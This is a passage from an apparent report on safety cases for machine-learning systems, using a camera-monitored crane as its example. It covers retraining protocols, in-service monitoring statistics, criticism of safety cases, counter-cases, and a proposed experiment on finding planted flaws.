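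A plan for the crane might allow retraining on new images from the same yard. The protocol would fix the training recipe, an unseen test set with 500 crouching workers, a maximum number of attempts and a rule for returning to the old version. This would work well for a modest claim, but a claim of 10⁻³ would still need new failure-free trials after each retraining. The bound on early risk would also start again from the assessor's initial doubt, although a record of successful updates might gradually reduce that doubt.

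Adelard's advice to start with simple uses also sets out what the safety case must prove at each stage. The first systems, such as software that predicts maintenance, would need a convincing argument that their failures cannot interfere with safety functions. The next systems would have limited control within hard limits and under conventional monitors. Later ones would be harder to monitor but have a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical uses would come last, and only with tight restrictions on the model.

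Monitoring in service then tests the claim. Suppose the yard has 50 demands a year. A system that meets 10⁻³ failures per demand has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one miss in a year, while a system that fails once in 100 demands has about a 39 per cent chance. A year with at least one miss therefore raises the odds that the system is the worse one about eightfold, while a clean year raises the odds that it is the better one by a factor of only 1.6. The dutyholder should write down beforehand what it will do after one miss, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat the miss as a fluke.

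### Criticism of safety cases

The best-known objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of this confirmation bias in 2011 and noted that there was little evidence that safety cases work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 had found a similar problem with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the safety case was careless and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because those who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

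In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* makes counterclaims and "counter-cases" part of the method. A counter-case is a complete argument that the system is unsafe. For the crane, a separate team would try to show that the cameras will miss somebody, and would have the budget to stage its own approaches. This is better than asking the original writers to list their doubts, since they would probably choose doubts they could dismiss. It still depends on the separate team being willing to embarrass the original writers.

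The objection that there is little evidence safety cases work is harder to answer. *Safety Cases*, a review by researchers in the field, examines how to appraise the evidence for the method and how to improve it. Accident rates are little help, because industries that adopted safety cases changed much else at the same time, and a company may produce a well-argued case because it was already careful. The alternatives share this weakness. As the 2021 report for ONR noted, nobody has explicitly validated the standards whose techniques dutyholders would otherwise follow.

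Some defenders of safety cases think much of their value comes from the work of writing them. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) suggests that people may produce good cases because they struggle, and asks whether AI would do any better. If the struggle helps people notice hazards, such as a rigger standing on the load, then using a language model to draft a fluent case in minutes could improve the document but remove that benefit.

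Researchers could test parts of this dispute by planting known flaws in a safety case, such as test images that also appear in the training set, and randomly assigning assessors to review it with or without writing a counter-case. The share of flaws each group found would be direct evidence of whether writing a counter-case helps. A study with ten flaws and a few dozen assessors would cost far less than the trials that safety cases rely on.
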